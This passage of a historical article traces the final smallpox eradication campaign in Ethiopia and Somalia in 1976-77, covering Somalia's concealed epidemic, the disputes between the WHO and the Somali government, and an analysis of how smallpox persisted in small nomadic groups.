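The programme had also grown too quickly, with more epidemiologists, vehicles, aircraft and local workers than its administrators could manage. Supplies arrived late, and the handling of cash for field workers had deteriorated. Helicopters were scheduled to fly as many as eight to ten hours a day, which exceeded safety limits and left too little time for maintenance.

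On 5 March 1976 the programme set up a special task force for the infected provinces. De Quadros became its chairman and Yemane Tekeste remained programme director. Robert Lavack, the Canadian who had led the first helicopter pilots, ran air operations, and John Copland came from WHO headquarters to manage finance. Weithaler moved to the provinces already free of smallpox. Tesfaye Temelso, an Ethiopian officer, and Bert van Ramshorst, a Dutch WHO epidemiologist, took over the Ogaden.

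They recruited more than 200 local people and organised a more systematic search. The WHO chartered light aircraft, and the Netherlands and the Norwegian Save the Children Foundation provided others. According to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, progress was rapid from then on. However, active outbreaks in Hararge fell from 19 in February to 7 in March but had risen to 14 by June. More thorough searching would have raised the counts even while containment was improving, so they do not show how quickly the reorganisation took effect.

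### Herders and river farmers

The staff could rarely trace an outbreak in the desert to its source. By the time they arrived, the group that had brought the infection had usually moved on. They gradually worked out that the virus was passing back and forth between the herders and the farmers settled along the Shebele river, which divided Hararge from Bale. (The Shabelle in Somalia is the same river.)

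This made the riverside settlements more important than their size suggested. The staff had counted the people there among the easiest to protect, but if any were left unvaccinated, they could catch the virus from infected herders and pass it to others. Clearing only the desert camps or only the farming villages would not have ended transmission.

In the summer of 1976 the river had its worst flood in decades. It destroyed roads and crossings and drove many villagers from their homes. It also washed away landing strips, Henderson said in a speech that autumn, reproduced in the Lasker Foundation's *World Health Organization*. The flood thus cut off the teams, by land and partly by air, from the area where herders and farmers were infecting each other.

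### Working among armed groups

In the highlands and the Ogaden, the programme's staff could often work where other government staff could not. How they gained access varied from place to place, as did the risks.

In the closed parts of the highlands, local recruits known to the government's opponents could sometimes travel widely to search for cases and vaccinate. They reached places that foreigners and outside officials could not, without waiting for the army to reopen a district. But being known did not always protect them. In Gojam, opponents of the government killed one worker and captured another, whom the staff presumed they had also killed. A separate passage in *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen* mentions two Ethiopian vaccinators killed on a single occasion, probably the same incident.

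Smallpox was killing few people by then. The programme recorded about 4,850 cases in 1975 and 1976 together, which would mean some 70 deaths at its overall fatality rate of 1.5 per cent. A stronger reason than preventing those deaths for looking for a mild disease in a war zone was that Ethiopia was the last known source of smallpox. While it remained one, every other country had to stay on guard.

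An armed escort could take a team into a hostile area only when fighting there had eased, and it associated the vaccinators with one side in the war. So did the government's rule on flights. The government had banned private aircraft to stop people from leaving the country, but it exempted the smallpox programme if an army officer was on board. De Quadros recalled no major difficulties with this, according to PAHO, and the officers were useful as interpreters. But where guerrillas were fighting the army, an officer in a helicopter could have made it a target.

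Flying was already dangerous. A bullet cut the fuel line of one helicopter, which caught fire and made a forced landing. Another got lost and ran out of fuel, and searchers took two days to find it. Nobody was hurt in either incident, but some pilots went home within days of reaching Ethiopia.

In the Ogaden the programme depended largely on the tolerance of the Somali guerrillas, who sometimes obstructed the teams but more often protected them. In one town they warned a team to leave because they were about to attack, and fighting broke out as the team's helicopter took off. On other occasions they attacked government buildings and killed the people inside, but left the staff of smallpox camps in the same towns alone. They evidently distinguished between the vaccinators and the government, although most of the vaccinators worked for a government programme.

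That tolerance was unreliable. Armed men occasionally kidnapped staff, including WHO advisers, and took them to Somalia, where United Nations officials negotiated their release. They also seized nine vehicles and drove them there, a serious loss for a programme with about 90 in the whole country. Still, the captives came back alive, unlike the two men in Gojam. Somalia's government sponsored the guerrillas, and the United Nations could negotiate with it. The sources mention no such channel to the armed groups in Gojam.

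Guerrilla consent was also of little use where the two sides were fighting. In the southern half of Bale, across the Shebele from Hararge, fighting between Ethiopian troops and guerrillas grew much worse in 1976, and no team could get in until mid-July.

### Dimo

On 22 July 1976, one of the teams that had entered southern Bale found smallpox in Dimo, a small nomad village. The first person there had fallen ill on 5 June, so the virus had been spreading for almost seven weeks, long enough for about three rounds of infection, while fighting kept the searchers out.

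Dimo was hard to find even in peacetime. Henderson described it as more than two and a half days' walk from the nearest market, in scrub desert without tracks. The market enquiries that worked in the highlands would probably have missed it.

The team began vaccinating at once. Sixteen people in the village caught smallpox, nine of whom had been variolated, evidently because the villagers had tried to protect themselves before help came. Some of the nine may have caught the disease from the variolation, and others may already have been infected when they received it. The records do not distinguish between these cases.

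The last patient was Amina Salat, a three-year-old girl who had been both variolated and vaccinated while she was incubating the disease. She fell ill on 9 August, 18 days after the team arrived. Given the usual incubation period, she had probably been infected around the time the team arrived or shortly afterwards. Nobody in Dimo is known to have caught smallpox after her.

By then the programme had 25 WHO epidemiologists, about 1,000 Ethiopian staff and some 90 vehicles, according to *The Completion of Global Certification*, the chapter of the WHO history on the final checks. The teams kept searching because they assumed there must still be smallpox somewhere in such a large country, with so many places they could not reach. They offered a reward for reporting a case, as the staff in Gonder had done since January 1975. In the south they also worked through the new farmers' cooperatives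 and town dwellers' associations, whose leaders could ask members to report anyone with a suspicious rash. The teams searched harder when the rains ended in September and October.

Between November 1978 and March 1979, surveillance teams revisited the sites of the last outbreaks in 64 of the 99 districts infected since 1971. They found two outbreaks that the programme had missed, both from before August 1976, but no sign of later transmission. They could not visit the other 35 districts, most of them in Eritrea and the Ogaden, because of fighting and the resettlement of rural people.

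In the autumn of 1976 the staff believed Amina Salat was probably the last person in the world to catch smallpox. They planned a press conference for the end of October, and television crews flew to Dimo to film her and the village.

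## Somalia's concealed epidemic, 1976 to March 1977

The announcement was delayed because on 27 September 1976 a laboratory in Atlanta reported poxvirus in specimens from two patients in Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia. The virus had been spreading inside Somalia for months, and both the Somali programme's staff and the WHO's own smallpox adviser in Mogadishu knew this. But the WHO had counted Somalia as free of smallpox, and its headquarters staff at first treated the two patients as late importations from Ethiopia.

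### Doubts about Somalia's reports

Staff at WHO headquarters had grown suspicious of Somalia during 1975 and early 1976 because its results were better than any other country's. Between October 1972 and February 1976 the government acknowledged 42 cases. It attributed 38 of them to infection in Ethiopia and claimed that those 38 people had infected only four others, all in one household.

The French territory next door had a very different record. *Somalia and Djibouti* reports 16 importations and 115 other cases there between late 1971 and 1974. Most of the 115 belonged to a single epidemic centred on Djibouti City, where a sick person would meet more people than a herder would in the desert. But even without that epidemic, 13 importations led to 14 more cases.

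The dates were also suspicious. Somalia supplied both the day the rash appeared and the day health workers detected it for 30 of its cases, and in 20 of those the gap was no more than three days. Even experienced doctors found it hard to recognise smallpox that early, and countries with good surveillance usually took a week or more to detect a case.

Somalia had no organised surveillance. In 1974 the government disbanded its vaccination teams and sent their members to a national literacy campaign, and later to drought-relief camps. At the end of 1975 it returned eight people to smallpox work, in two teams that also vaccinated against tuberculosis and could visit less than a third of the country in a year. The WHO first learned of some cases through a foreign embassy in Mogadishu, and the government confirmed them only after the WHO asked.

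Somalia's vaccination figures were no more reliable. The programme director's claim of 85 per cent coverage was plausible on paper, because by the end of 1974 the teams had toured the country twice and recorded nearly 3.5 million vaccinations, about one for every inhabitant. But they had worked from village to village and house to house, and the plan covered nomads, who made up half the population, only if the teams met them at water-holes or on the road. Nobody checked properly whom the teams had missed.

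Evidence from 1977 indicated that at best 60 to 80 per cent of settled people had been vaccinated, and 10 to 20 per cent of nomads in the south. If nomads elsewhere were no better protected, roughly a third to a half of all Somalis had been vaccinated. The Ethiopian programme had overestimated its coverage in the Ogaden in much the same way.

On 23 February 1976, after Somalia had reported four importations within a few weeks, Henderson warned in a letter that smallpox might become endemic there just as it was coming under control in Ethiopia. He had seen this happen before, when Botswana was reinfected just as South Africa was having its last cases.

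Somalia reported one case that month and then none for half a year. The embassies reported nothing either. WHO staff were busy with Ethiopia and with certifying other countries, and none went to Somalia to investigate. According to the WHO history, they should have. They did not go partly because both Somali and WHO staff had come to assume that an imported case could not make the disease endemic again. Endemic smallpox had disappeared from Somalia in about 1962 without any effective vaccination campaign, apparently because susceptible people lived too far apart.

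### Why officials kept quiet

It is not clear when in 1976 smallpox re-established itself. WHO field staff later heard that hospitals had admitted suspected cases by June, and there were vaguer reports of sizeable outbreaks earlier in the year. More people were crossing the border by then. The Western Somalia Liberation Front had a liaison office in Mogadishu and training camps near the border, and its fighters crossed back and forth along with the herders.

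Somali health staff hoped to stop the outbreaks without telling anyone. This was risky, but they had some reason to think it might work, since earlier importations had died out. Somalia may even have contained some of them in secret. *Somalia and Djibouti* concludes that hiding outbreaks while trying to contain them led to disaster, but the WHO would probably have no record of outbreaks that a country had hidden and contained successfully.

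Poor relations with Ethiopia made it harder for Somalia to admit that it had smallpox. Staff from the two programmes met periodically at border posts, but the meetings had become bitter, and each side doubted the other's work. The Somalis had criticised the Ethiopian programme in the Ogaden for years, sometimes with good reason, and as late as September 1976 they did not believe that Ethiopia had ended transmission. If it had, Somalia would be the last infected country in the world. Ethiopia, a rival that Somalia was preparing to fight, would have finished first with far fewer health workers and roads for its size.

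The influx of WHO specialists added to the resentment, because the Somalis regarded it as bad publicity. On 11 November the WHO's representative in Mogadishu told his regional director that the authorities saw the timing as "some kind of international conspiracy", since Ethiopia had apparently become free of smallpox almost as the world learned that Somalia was infected. The government probably also had military reasons for keeping foreigners away from the countryside, given the camps near the border.

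Most of this evidence comes from the WHO's side. Henderson, Arita and Ivan Ladnyi, who wrote its history with two others, were parties to the disputes that followed, and the book's account of Somali opinion draws on letters between WHO officials. The history is more convincing where it embarrasses the WHO, as in its admission that the organisation's own adviser knew of the epidemic. He had evidently not told Geneva, since its staff spent the autumn looking for the source in Ethiopia.

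### How the outbreak came to light

On 14 September 1976, Somali staff took specimens from two patients in Mogadishu and submitted them to the WHO. Three things seem to have persuaded officials to do this after months of silence.

On 30 August 1976, Henderson sent a letter, with a copy to Mogadishu, about the planned announcement, which he thought the WHO might make jointly with the Secretary-General at the United Nations General Assembly. If smallpox were found in Somalia after that, the embarrassment would be much greater.

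Bert van Ramshorst, the WHO epidemiologist who had helped to reorganise the work in the Ethiopian Ogaden, crossed into Somali territory on 8 September. Border police detained him and handed him to the security authorities, who took him to Mogadishu that night. The United Nations Development Programme's representative in Mogadishu did not learn of the detention until 13 September. Meanwhile, van Ramshorst exchanged information with the WHO's smallpox adviser and met the Minister of Health, whom he impressed. The adviser reported afterwards that Somali health officials now appreciated for the first time how much work was going on across the border, and that Ethiopia might really be free of smallpox.

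Finally, the disease had reached the capital, where it was harder to hide. The first of the two patients had entered hospital on 1 September, but officials took no specimens from either until the 14th. The second patient was admitted that day, and the United Nations had learned about van Ramshorst the day before. The timing suggests his visit mattered at least as much as the patients did.

The officials disclosed only part of what they knew. By the end of September they had five patients in an isolation hospital, aged 16 to 70, who had fallen ill between 30 August and 23 September. All five said they had been living in one of two desert areas of Ethiopia, had walked to the border 8 to 10 days before they became ill, and had then taken a bus about 400 kilometres to Mogadishu. Their account would mean that the outbreak came from Ethiopia.

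### A search in the wrong country

Arita flew to Mogadishu at once, where he and Somali staff questioned the patients repeatedly. The patients' story was believable. One of the two areas lay south-west of Dimo, where Ethiopia's last known outbreak had just ended, and the other was further south-east, near the border. Guerrilla warfare had kept Ethiopian teams out of that province until shortly before. Two patients also said they had seen other people there with a similar rash. It remains unclear whether officials had coached the patients or whether some really had come from Ethiopia.

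Arita travelled to the border to pass the details to WHO epidemiologists on the other side. Eight Ethiopian sanitarians, five WHO epidemiologists and 150 search workers then covered the two areas repeatedly over six months, using vehicles, helicopters and an aeroplane. They found no evidence of smallpox there after July.

Somali teams and WHO advisers searched the Somali side of the border in October. The larger of two searches lasted over three weeks and covered a strip about 500 kilometres long and 100 wide. The searchers found vaccination scars on 74 per cent of some 12,000 people in about 30 villages and on 68 per cent of 1,200 nomads at watering places. All the nomads said they had not seen smallpox for at least two years. These scar rates were several times higher than the 10 to 20 per cent later estimated for southern nomads, perhaps because the searchers went to the watering places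 where vaccinators had always worked.

The public still knew of only a few isolated cases. On 18 October, the New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported in *Lost smallpox?* (1976) that health workers were seeking the source of five cases among nomads in Ethiopia and Somalia.

Henderson went further in his speech at the Lasker Awards that autumn. According to the text reproduced by the Lasker Foundation, he called the containment in Mogadishu "rapid and thorough" and traced the outbreak there to one of the last outbreaks in Ethiopia. He thought it increasingly probable that the patient who had fallen ill on 23 September was the last in the world. He said 57 days had passed since then, which dates the speech to about 19 November. But Somalia had officially reported 20 cases by the end of October and reported more in November. The speech was therefore wrong even by the official figures, which omitted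 most of the patients.

### The hospital's two registers

In Mogadishu, the government would not let the WHO's epidemiologists visit infected houses with Somali health staff or question patients at the hospital. It also refused the WHO's proposal to reward anyone who reported a case. Vaccinators worked only by day, when most adults were out.

Although officials were hiding how big the outbreak was, the government was making a large effort of its own to end it. On two nights in October, searchers went through the city house by house. The programme's 60 workers took the northern part, where the known patients had lived, and 2,000 other people, including police, took the rest. Vaccinators worked through the whole city from 28 October to 15 November.

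Staff could document a source of infection for only 10 of the first 20 patients. In November, however, the official figures showed just nine new cases, eight of them with a clear source, and WHO staff hoped that the outbreak was ending.

The hospital, however, was admitting smallpox patients to two parts of the building and reporting those in only one. The official register for 1976 had 34 names. In 1978 WHO staff obtained the unofficial register, which showed that the hospital had admitted more than 500 smallpox patients in 1976. People who stayed at home were in neither register. Hundreds of unreported patients could have passed on the virus, so the links that epidemiologists had drawn between the known cases may have been wrong.

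Later work repeats the smaller figure. Hanson, an epidemiologist who joined the WHO's campaign in Somalia in July 1977, published a memoir in a Somali health journal, *The last smallpox outbreaks in the world* (2024). He gives 39 cases for the whole Mogadishu outbreak, 13 of them without a known source, and does not mention the concealment. In *Transcribed Historic Data from the Last Recorded Smallpox Outbreaks in Somalia, 1976-1977* (2025), Khan, Williams and colleagues copied the WHO's handwritten list of cases into a database for epidemic modellers. The list has 3,255 cases, but Somalia reported 3,229 in 1977 alone, so it can include few of the hidden patients of 1976. Anyone who uses it to estimate how fast the virus spread will be missing most of the cases from the first months.

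### The dispute over a national search

If the first patients had not caught smallpox in Ethiopia, they must have caught it in Somalia. By November WHO staff thought infected nomads might have moved deep into the country. Nobody had systematically searched the five other regions of southern Somalia.

Somali and WHO staff drew up a plan for a two-month search. The WHO would spend $350,000 on local costs and ten more vehicles bought in Kenya, about as much as it had spent on smallpox in Somalia over the previous ten years. The Director-General approved the plan by telegram on 11 November and said he would announce the end of smallpox at the WHO Executive Board in January if the search found no hidden outbreaks.

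Three days later the minister replied that Somalia would not have had the problem if Ethiopia had acted prudently, and he asked for $2 million. He said his government would spare no effort, but it did not give permission for the search.

The WHO then arranged for Ladnyi, an Assistant Director-General, to visit Mogadishu in early December. As his visit approached, the government let WHO epidemiologists spend one day in each southern region, and on 15 December it allowed the same visits in the north. The epidemiologists met regional health officials, who all denied that their regions had smallpox. Ladnyi also won regular access to the hospital and permission for his staff to investigate throughout the city, but the minister would not allow a search elsewhere for less than $2 million, which the WHO considered exorbitant and did not have.

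In January 1977, vaccinators in Mogadishu began to visit patients' contacts and neighbours at night as well as by day. The city reported its last case of the outbreak on 17 January, and repeated night searches that month and in February found no others. The report was roughly right, although the two registers had given good reason to distrust it. Thousands of people searched Somalia later that year and found only five more cases in Mogadishu.

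The deadlock over the countryside ended on 21 January, during the Executive Board's meeting in Geneva. The Director-General, Ladnyi and others met privately with the Somali member of the board, who agreed that the WHO should recruit six more epidemiologists, one for each of six areas of southern Somalia, and that an intensive search should begin in late March. The WHO would pay the $350,000 it had offered in November. Mogadishu had reported its last case four days earlier, so the government may have thought a search was now less likely to embarrass it.

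The minister's figure looks less exorbitant in hindsight. The WHO spent $98,853 on smallpox in Somalia in 1976 and $2,193,648 in 1977, 22 times as much and slightly more than he had demanded. He may have known how many patients his ministry was hiding, and so had a better idea than the WHO of what stopping the epidemic would cost, or he may simply have been bargaining. Finding the epidemic did not require $2 million, however. Searchers discovered it within days of starting in March, and most of the later money went on containing it. The search began more than four months after the WHO first offered to pay for one, long enough for about eight rounds of infection.

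### The second false ending

From late January to the middle of March, smallpox again seemed to have ended. Cooperation improved in February, when Somalia appointed a new programme manager, Abdullahi Deria, who had just returned from studying tropical medicine abroad. He and Ehsan Shafa of the WHO planned the search. In March they also introduced the reward that the authorities had rejected in the autumn, 200 Somali shillings (about $32) for anyone who reported a case. WHO staff knew there had been more patients than the official 39 but did not expect to find many outbreaks.

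A warning had already come from Kenya, where health workers discovered an outbreak on 30 January in a village near the Somali border. A young man had come home from a religious school in Mogadishu and fallen ill on 26 December. He infected his sister and her three children, then went back to Somalia. Teams looked for him in and around the capital and, in February, in a town 80 kilometres to the north, probably Jowhar, where Hanson believes he had been staying before he fell ill. They found neither the man nor any smallpox.

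He could have caught the virus from an unreported patient in Mogadishu or from someone elsewhere in the country. Investigators could not determine which, partly because the Somali government had asked that the national search not document past outbreaks. This spared officials an inquiry into what they had hidden, but the searchers lost information about where the virus had been and might have gone next.

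On 15 March 1977 Arita and Wilfred Koinange, Kenya's director of health services, brought together health staff from Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and the Sudan in Nairobi. The last reported case in Mogadishu had been eight weeks earlier. Each delegation described its surveillance and hoped that transmission had ended.

A. I. Idris of the Sudan was not convinced. He pointed out that, however good the surveillance seemed, nobody had found a link between the Kenyan outbreak and the last outbreaks in Mogadishu. The gap meant that somebody had missed cases, and he argued that no country could relax until they were found. Henderson had reasoned the same way the previous autumn, when he calculated that at least two rounds of infection were missing between Ethiopia's last outbreaks and the first patients in Mogadishu. Both men were right to infer missed cases from these gaps, despite the absence of reports.

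The four countries agreed to search for six months, giving priority to the Ogaden, and then meet again. They would go from house to house, search separately among nomads, and collect specimens even from people who seemed to have chickenpox. They would send rumours about one another's territory through Geneva. Somalia planned to use 300 search workers and 19 vehicles, Ethiopia 224 workers, 18 vehicles and two helicopters, and Kenya 384 people and 16 vehicles.

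### The first discoveries

Soon after the Somali delegation returned, Deria told the WHO's advisers about two cases in Bakool, a region on the Ethiopian border. They were the first that Somalia had officially reported outside Mogadishu since the outbreak began. Local people told investigators that the first patient had been in an Ethiopian village two weeks earlier. The Ethiopians checked the village and found no past or present smallpox. A few days later another case turned up much further south, with no known source, and on 24 March there was one more.

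By mid-April the searchers had found 29 cases and were finding more every day. Villagers told them there had been outbreaks outside the capital in 1976. In one of these, 17 people caught smallpox in November and December, while regional officials were assuring visiting epidemiologists that they had no cases. The regional medical officer and the WHO's smallpox adviser both confirmed the outbreak at the time, but neither the government nor the WHO officially reported it.

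The Ministry of Health had by now told its staff to report cases, but many people still hid them. Abdul Gadir El Sid, the Sudanese sanitarian who had searched western Gojam in 1974, was working in Somalia as a WHO consultant. In one village he saw people with what looked like fresh pockmarks, but everyone denied any recent cases. He took the wheel from his driver and deliberately drove into deep mud. A crowd came out to push the car, including four people with active smallpox. His colleague Stanley Foster, who tells the story in the CDC's *Zero Smallpox Issue*, a 1979 staff newsletter, puts the number of hidden patients at five and recalls that concealment by the public was "the rule" when El Sid arrived.

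These villagers had their own reasons to hide cases, since neighbours might still shun a family that admitted to one. Although a ministry could reverse its policy with one instruction, the searchers had to win over each village and camp separately. In April they documented 157 cases in more than 40 outbreaks.

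## How smallpox persisted in small nomadic groups

Half of the outbreaks in April 1977 were among nomads, the group in which Somali, Ethiopian and WHO staff had least expected smallpox to last. Nomadic groups averaged no more than 30 to 40 people and lived in desert that seldom had more than one or two inhabitants per square kilometre. *Somalia and Djibouti* lists three mistakes that led to the epidemic. The first was the assumption that smallpox could hardly keep spreading among so few people. The other two were the concealment of cases and the WHO's weak support for surveillance.

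### Why staff expected smallpox to die out

Smallpox could persist in a community only with a large and regular supply of susceptible people, as *Smallpox and Its Eradication* explains. Births and migration provided that supply in a city. A camp of 40 people would have few births, so once the virus had infected everyone susceptible, it would have to reach another camp quickly or die out.

Somalia's history seemed to confirm this. Endemic smallpox had disappeared there in about 1962, when the government was vaccinating only 20,000 to 50,000 people a year, mainly townspeople who needed certificates to travel. In 1967 a WHO medical officer found no vaccination scars among rural children under eight. Yet the only smallpox Somalia recorded between 1963 and 1971 was an importation in 1966. In the French territory next door, there had been only occasional outbreaks after importations since at least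 1930. Two of these, with 110 cases in 1959 and 52 in 1966, each ended within about two months.

This evidence had two weaknesses. Reporting was poor in both countries, so short chains of infection could have gone unrecorded. The French territory's two outbreaks were also a doubtful guide to how long the mild form could last, because about 12 per cent of the patients died in each, which means they had variola major.

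Surveys of pockmarks in 1978 supported the view that large outbreaks had been rare, though they may have missed small ones because variola minor leaves fewer scars. Smallpox was new to most nomads in southern Somalia, where the last large outbreaks had been in 1938. Its long absence had reassured the staff, but it had also left the nomads with almost no immunity. Of the 3,022 patients of 1977 whose ages are known, 1,408 were 15 or older, and the patients' age distribution closely matched that of the general population. Where smallpox was common, most adults would already have had it.

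### The reproduction number and the immunity threshold

Whether an infection spreads or dies out depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each case infects. Each generation of cases is larger than the last if R is above 1, and the chain of infection eventually ends if R is below 1. R₀ is the value in a population where nobody is immune and nobody intervenes, while the effective R is the value in real conditions. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America, relates the effective R to circumstances such as how many people have been vaccinated.

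If a fraction v of the population is immune, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, then R = (1 − v) × R₀. For R to fall below 1, v must exceed the immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R₀. This threshold is 50 per cent if R₀ is 2, and 83 per cent if R₀ is 6.

Estimates of R₀ for smallpox vary widely. *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations* criticizes the spread of earlier figures, from 1.5 to more than 20, and derives a range of 3.5 to 6 from isolated populations before the twentieth century. Much of the variation comes from the assumptions. Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner (2008), in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, list estimates of 1.1 and 6.9 for the same 1967 outbreak in Abakaliki, Nigeria. The lower estimate assumes that nobody was immune at the start and that people mixed at random, so it attributes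 the effects of immunity to poor transmission of the virus. The higher one allows for existing immunity and uneven mixing.

A later reanalysis of the same outbreak, *Modelling and Bayesian analysis of the Abakaliki Smallpox Data* (2016), puts R₀ close to 8 but describes the number as hard to apply directly, because most transmission took place inside housing compounds so small that the virus quickly ran short of people to infect. The same problem arises in a nomad camp of 40 people, where each case cannot keep infecting eight others for long.

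There is also no good estimate of R₀ for variola minor. Nishiura and colleagues give no separate figure for it and describe its epidemiology as only partly clarified. Its R₀ could be higher or lower than that of variola major, because patients with mild disease may have shed less virus but kept moving about and met more people.

Khan and colleagues transcribed the WHO's list of Somali cases and planned to estimate R from it with two models. The list gives dates, villages and outbreak numbers. According to their description of the data, *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* (2026), the size of each community and the patients' vaccination histories appear only on separate outbreak sheets. These sheets cover a minority of the cases, and the team did not transcribe either item. Without this information, it is difficult to tell whether an outbreak stayed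 small because the virus spread slowly or because few people could catch it.

Even so, the formula is enough to show how exposed the nomads were. With 10 to 20 per cent of them immune, R would have been below 1 only if R₀ was less than about 1.1 to 1.25. The staff had worked from much higher figures. If coverage in the Ogaden had been 60 per cent, as they mistakenly estimated, R would have been below 1 for any R₀ up to 2.5. With the 85 per cent coverage that Somalia claimed, the limit would have been about 6.7. Anyone who believed those figures could reasonably expect the virus to disappear.

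### Five long outbreaks

Field staff in 1977 were surprised by how slowly smallpox passed through unvaccinated nomad camps. *Somalia and Djibouti* reports five groups of fewer than 100 people in which the disease lasted three months or more. If R₀ among nomads had been close to 6, smallpox should have passed through an unvaccinated camp in a few weeks.

| People in the group | Cases | Days from first case to last | New cases per 16 days |
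|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 14 | 163 | 1.3 |
| 44 | 19 | 155 | 1.9 |
| 35 | 24 | 152 | 2.4 |
| 98 | 20 | 106 | 2.9 |
| 75 | 23 | 95 | 3.7 |

The last column excludes the first case and uses 16 days as the length of one generation of infection (the average incubation period plus a few days of illness). Containment ended the outbreaks in the groups of 35 and 98 people early. Without it, the virus might have lasted longer.

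The five groups prove that smallpox could persist for months in a small camp, but not how often it did. Among 90 outbreaks that began between January and March 1977 and have usable dates, 35 lasted more than 60 days. But the national search started only in late March, and the government had asked searchers not to document past outbreaks, so short ones from January and February are probably missing. Most of the early outbreaks were also in larger communities. Of 75 places first infected in those months whose population is known, only nine had fewer than 100 people.

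There had been some warning from West Africa, where communities of only about 200 people had often sustained smallpox for six or more generations of transmission. The Somali groups were much smaller.

### The group that Foster and El Sid traced

Stanley Foster and Abdul Gadir El Sid reconstructed the history of one of the five groups, the Mandeelo of Bakool region, from June 1976 to August 1977. During those months the group moved around an area of about 70 by 35 kilometres. Its first case of smallpox occurred in February 1977. The disease then spread slowly, with only one or two cases in each generation, and 19 people had caught it by the time the outbreak ended 155 days later.

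At 16 days each, 155 days is about ten generations, so the 18 cases after the first came at a rate of fewer than two per generation. Since the number of cases hardly changed from one generation to the next, R, the average number of people each patient infected, must have been about one. If every case had infected 1.8 others, and there had been enough people to infect, the fifth generation alone would have had 19 cases, as many as the whole outbreak. R was far below the published estimates of R₀, although most of the group was unvaccinated.

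The size of the group is uncertain. The text of *Somalia and Djibouti* gives 44 members, seven of them previously vaccinated, while its map caption gives 46, of whom 34 were unvaccinated. Nomadic families often moved from one group to another, so both totals could be right for different dates. The discrepancy makes little difference to the estimated rate of spread, because either 34 or 37 people were unvaccinated, and at least 15 of them escaped the disease or had it too mildly for anyone to notice.

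With only one or two patients at a time, the outbreak could end simply because no patient happened to infect anyone else. It probably didn't end because everyone who could catch smallpox had already caught it.

The reconstruction is also limited because Foster and El Sid must have relied on the herders' memories for the earlier months, and the group was not isolated from others. Some of the 19 patients may have caught the virus from another camp. If so, the group still had smallpox for all five months, but not through a single chain of transmission.

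### How a slow chain outlasts a fast one

If each case infects five others in a group with 37 susceptible people, the outbreak ends in about seven weeks. The first patient infects five people, those five infect most of the rest, and the remaining people are infected in the third generation. If each case infects only one other person, the virus could in principle persist in the same group for more than a year.

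Most slow chains end by chance much sooner than that. If the number of people each patient infects varies at random around an average of one (a Poisson distribution), a chain has only about a one-in-six chance of reaching a tenth generation, even where susceptible people never run short. For every group like the Mandeelo, then, smallpox should have died out earlier in about five others. This fits the belief that the disease usually disappeared among nomads, but a few long outbreaks were to be expected once it had entered enough groups.

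The reasons smallpox spread so slowly are inferred. Men and older boys were often away with the herds, so fewer people would have been near a patient on the most infectious days. Variola minor may also have passed much more easily within a family than between families. In a São Paulo district in 1956, it spread within households and school classes but seldom outside them.

An outbreak in one group could not sustain an epidemic by itself, however long it lasted. Each infected group had to infect at least one other, on average, before its own outbreak ended. This is the same threshold as before, applied to groups instead of people. If an infected group had a one-in-ten chance each week of passing the virus on, a seven-week outbreak would start 0.7 new ones on average, and the disease would die out. A 22-week outbreak like that of the Mandeelo would start 2.2. The one-in-ten chance is only an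 example, and it favours the slow outbreak because it assumes that a camp with one patient is as likely to spread the virus as a camp with ten. That is reasonable if groups met rarely, since a short outbreak might begin and end between two meetings. If they met constantly, a fast outbreak with many patients at once could infect more neighbouring groups than a slow one.

Groups of Somali herders often exchanged members, and people customarily visited the sick. Fewer than a quarter of the camps stayed in one place for more than a week. The Mandeelo outbreak began in the dry season and continued through the rains, when nomads travelled most.

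In September 1977, Hanson saw an outbreak among nomads near Baardheere, in south-western Somalia. Smallpox had been passing between family groups since at least the beginning of August, and an earlier visitor had mistaken it for chickenpox. By the time the teams isolated the patients, it had reached five settlements but caused only 18 cases. A search that missed one such settlement could let the virus persist for months, which was one reason the programme later decided to vaccinate wherever it searched.

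### What had changed since the 1960s

Smallpox could persist in this way in 1977, yet it had disappeared in about 1962. *Somalia and Djibouti* attributes the difference mainly to a larger nomadic population, which refugees had joined, and to more contact, because drought, famine and war had crowded people together at water-holes and feeding camps.

Rough counts of the people involved exist for several of these movements, including the flight from the Ogaden during the drought of 1974 and 1975. In 1975 Somalia also began a programme to settle more than 100,000 nomads in its southern farming areas, where plantations already drew seasonal workers from the desert. Most of the outbreaks of 1977 were in that part of the country, between the Juba and Shabelle rivers. But nobody measured how much more often the groups met, or how many infections resulted.

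Somalia reported 19 imported cases of smallpox between January 1975 and February 1976. Many were among refugees living in relief camps, so the virus did reach crowded places, although officials reported no further spread.

The war of 1977 is a weaker explanation for the start of the epidemic, because the Somali army occupied most of the Ogaden only in July, after the epidemic had peaked in June. The war eventually sent tens of thousands of refugees into the border areas of Somalia and Djibouti, but the earlier movements of guerrillas and herders across the border are more likely to have contributed.

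In March 1977 more than 15,000 people attended a 15-day religious festival in southern Bakool. That area and the neighbouring district of Baidoa, in Bay region, became the centre of the epidemic, and Bakool and Bay together recorded 2,164 of the year's 3,229 cases. The place and date make it very plausible that the festival spread the disease. However, the rains began the same month and set the herders moving, and the national search began soon afterwards, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase the festival caused.

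Falling immunity could explain part of the difference even if contact between nomads did not increase. In 1962, anyone over about 24 might still have had immunity from infection in the 1938 outbreaks, and Somalis had until then commonly practised variolation when smallpox appeared. By 1977 variolation had largely stopped, and only people approaching 40 or older could have lived through those outbreaks. The evidence for low immunity in 1977, which comes from vaccination scars and patients' ages, is better than any evidence on how often nomads met.

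## The emergency campaign in Somalia, May to October 1977

By mid-May 1977, searchers had recorded 470 cases of smallpox in 140 outbreaks across nine regions of southern Somalia, according to Hanson. They had 19 vehicles, 11 of them more than five years old. In Geneva, delegates to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, were worried about that autumn's pilgrimage to Mecca. People with variola minor might feel well enough to travel and could infect pilgrims from Asia and the rest of Africa.

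### The disaster declaration and the airlift

The WHO was running out of money for smallpox, and new vehicles would take at least a year to come from the factory. On 16 May its staff telephoned the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator, which could appeal worldwide for help. The office would do so only if Somalia officially declared the epidemic a disaster beyond its means and the United Nations Development Programme's representative in Mogadishu agreed that the emergency justified the request. The WHO sent a telex to Mogadishu, and on 18 May the government made the declaration and appealed for assistance.

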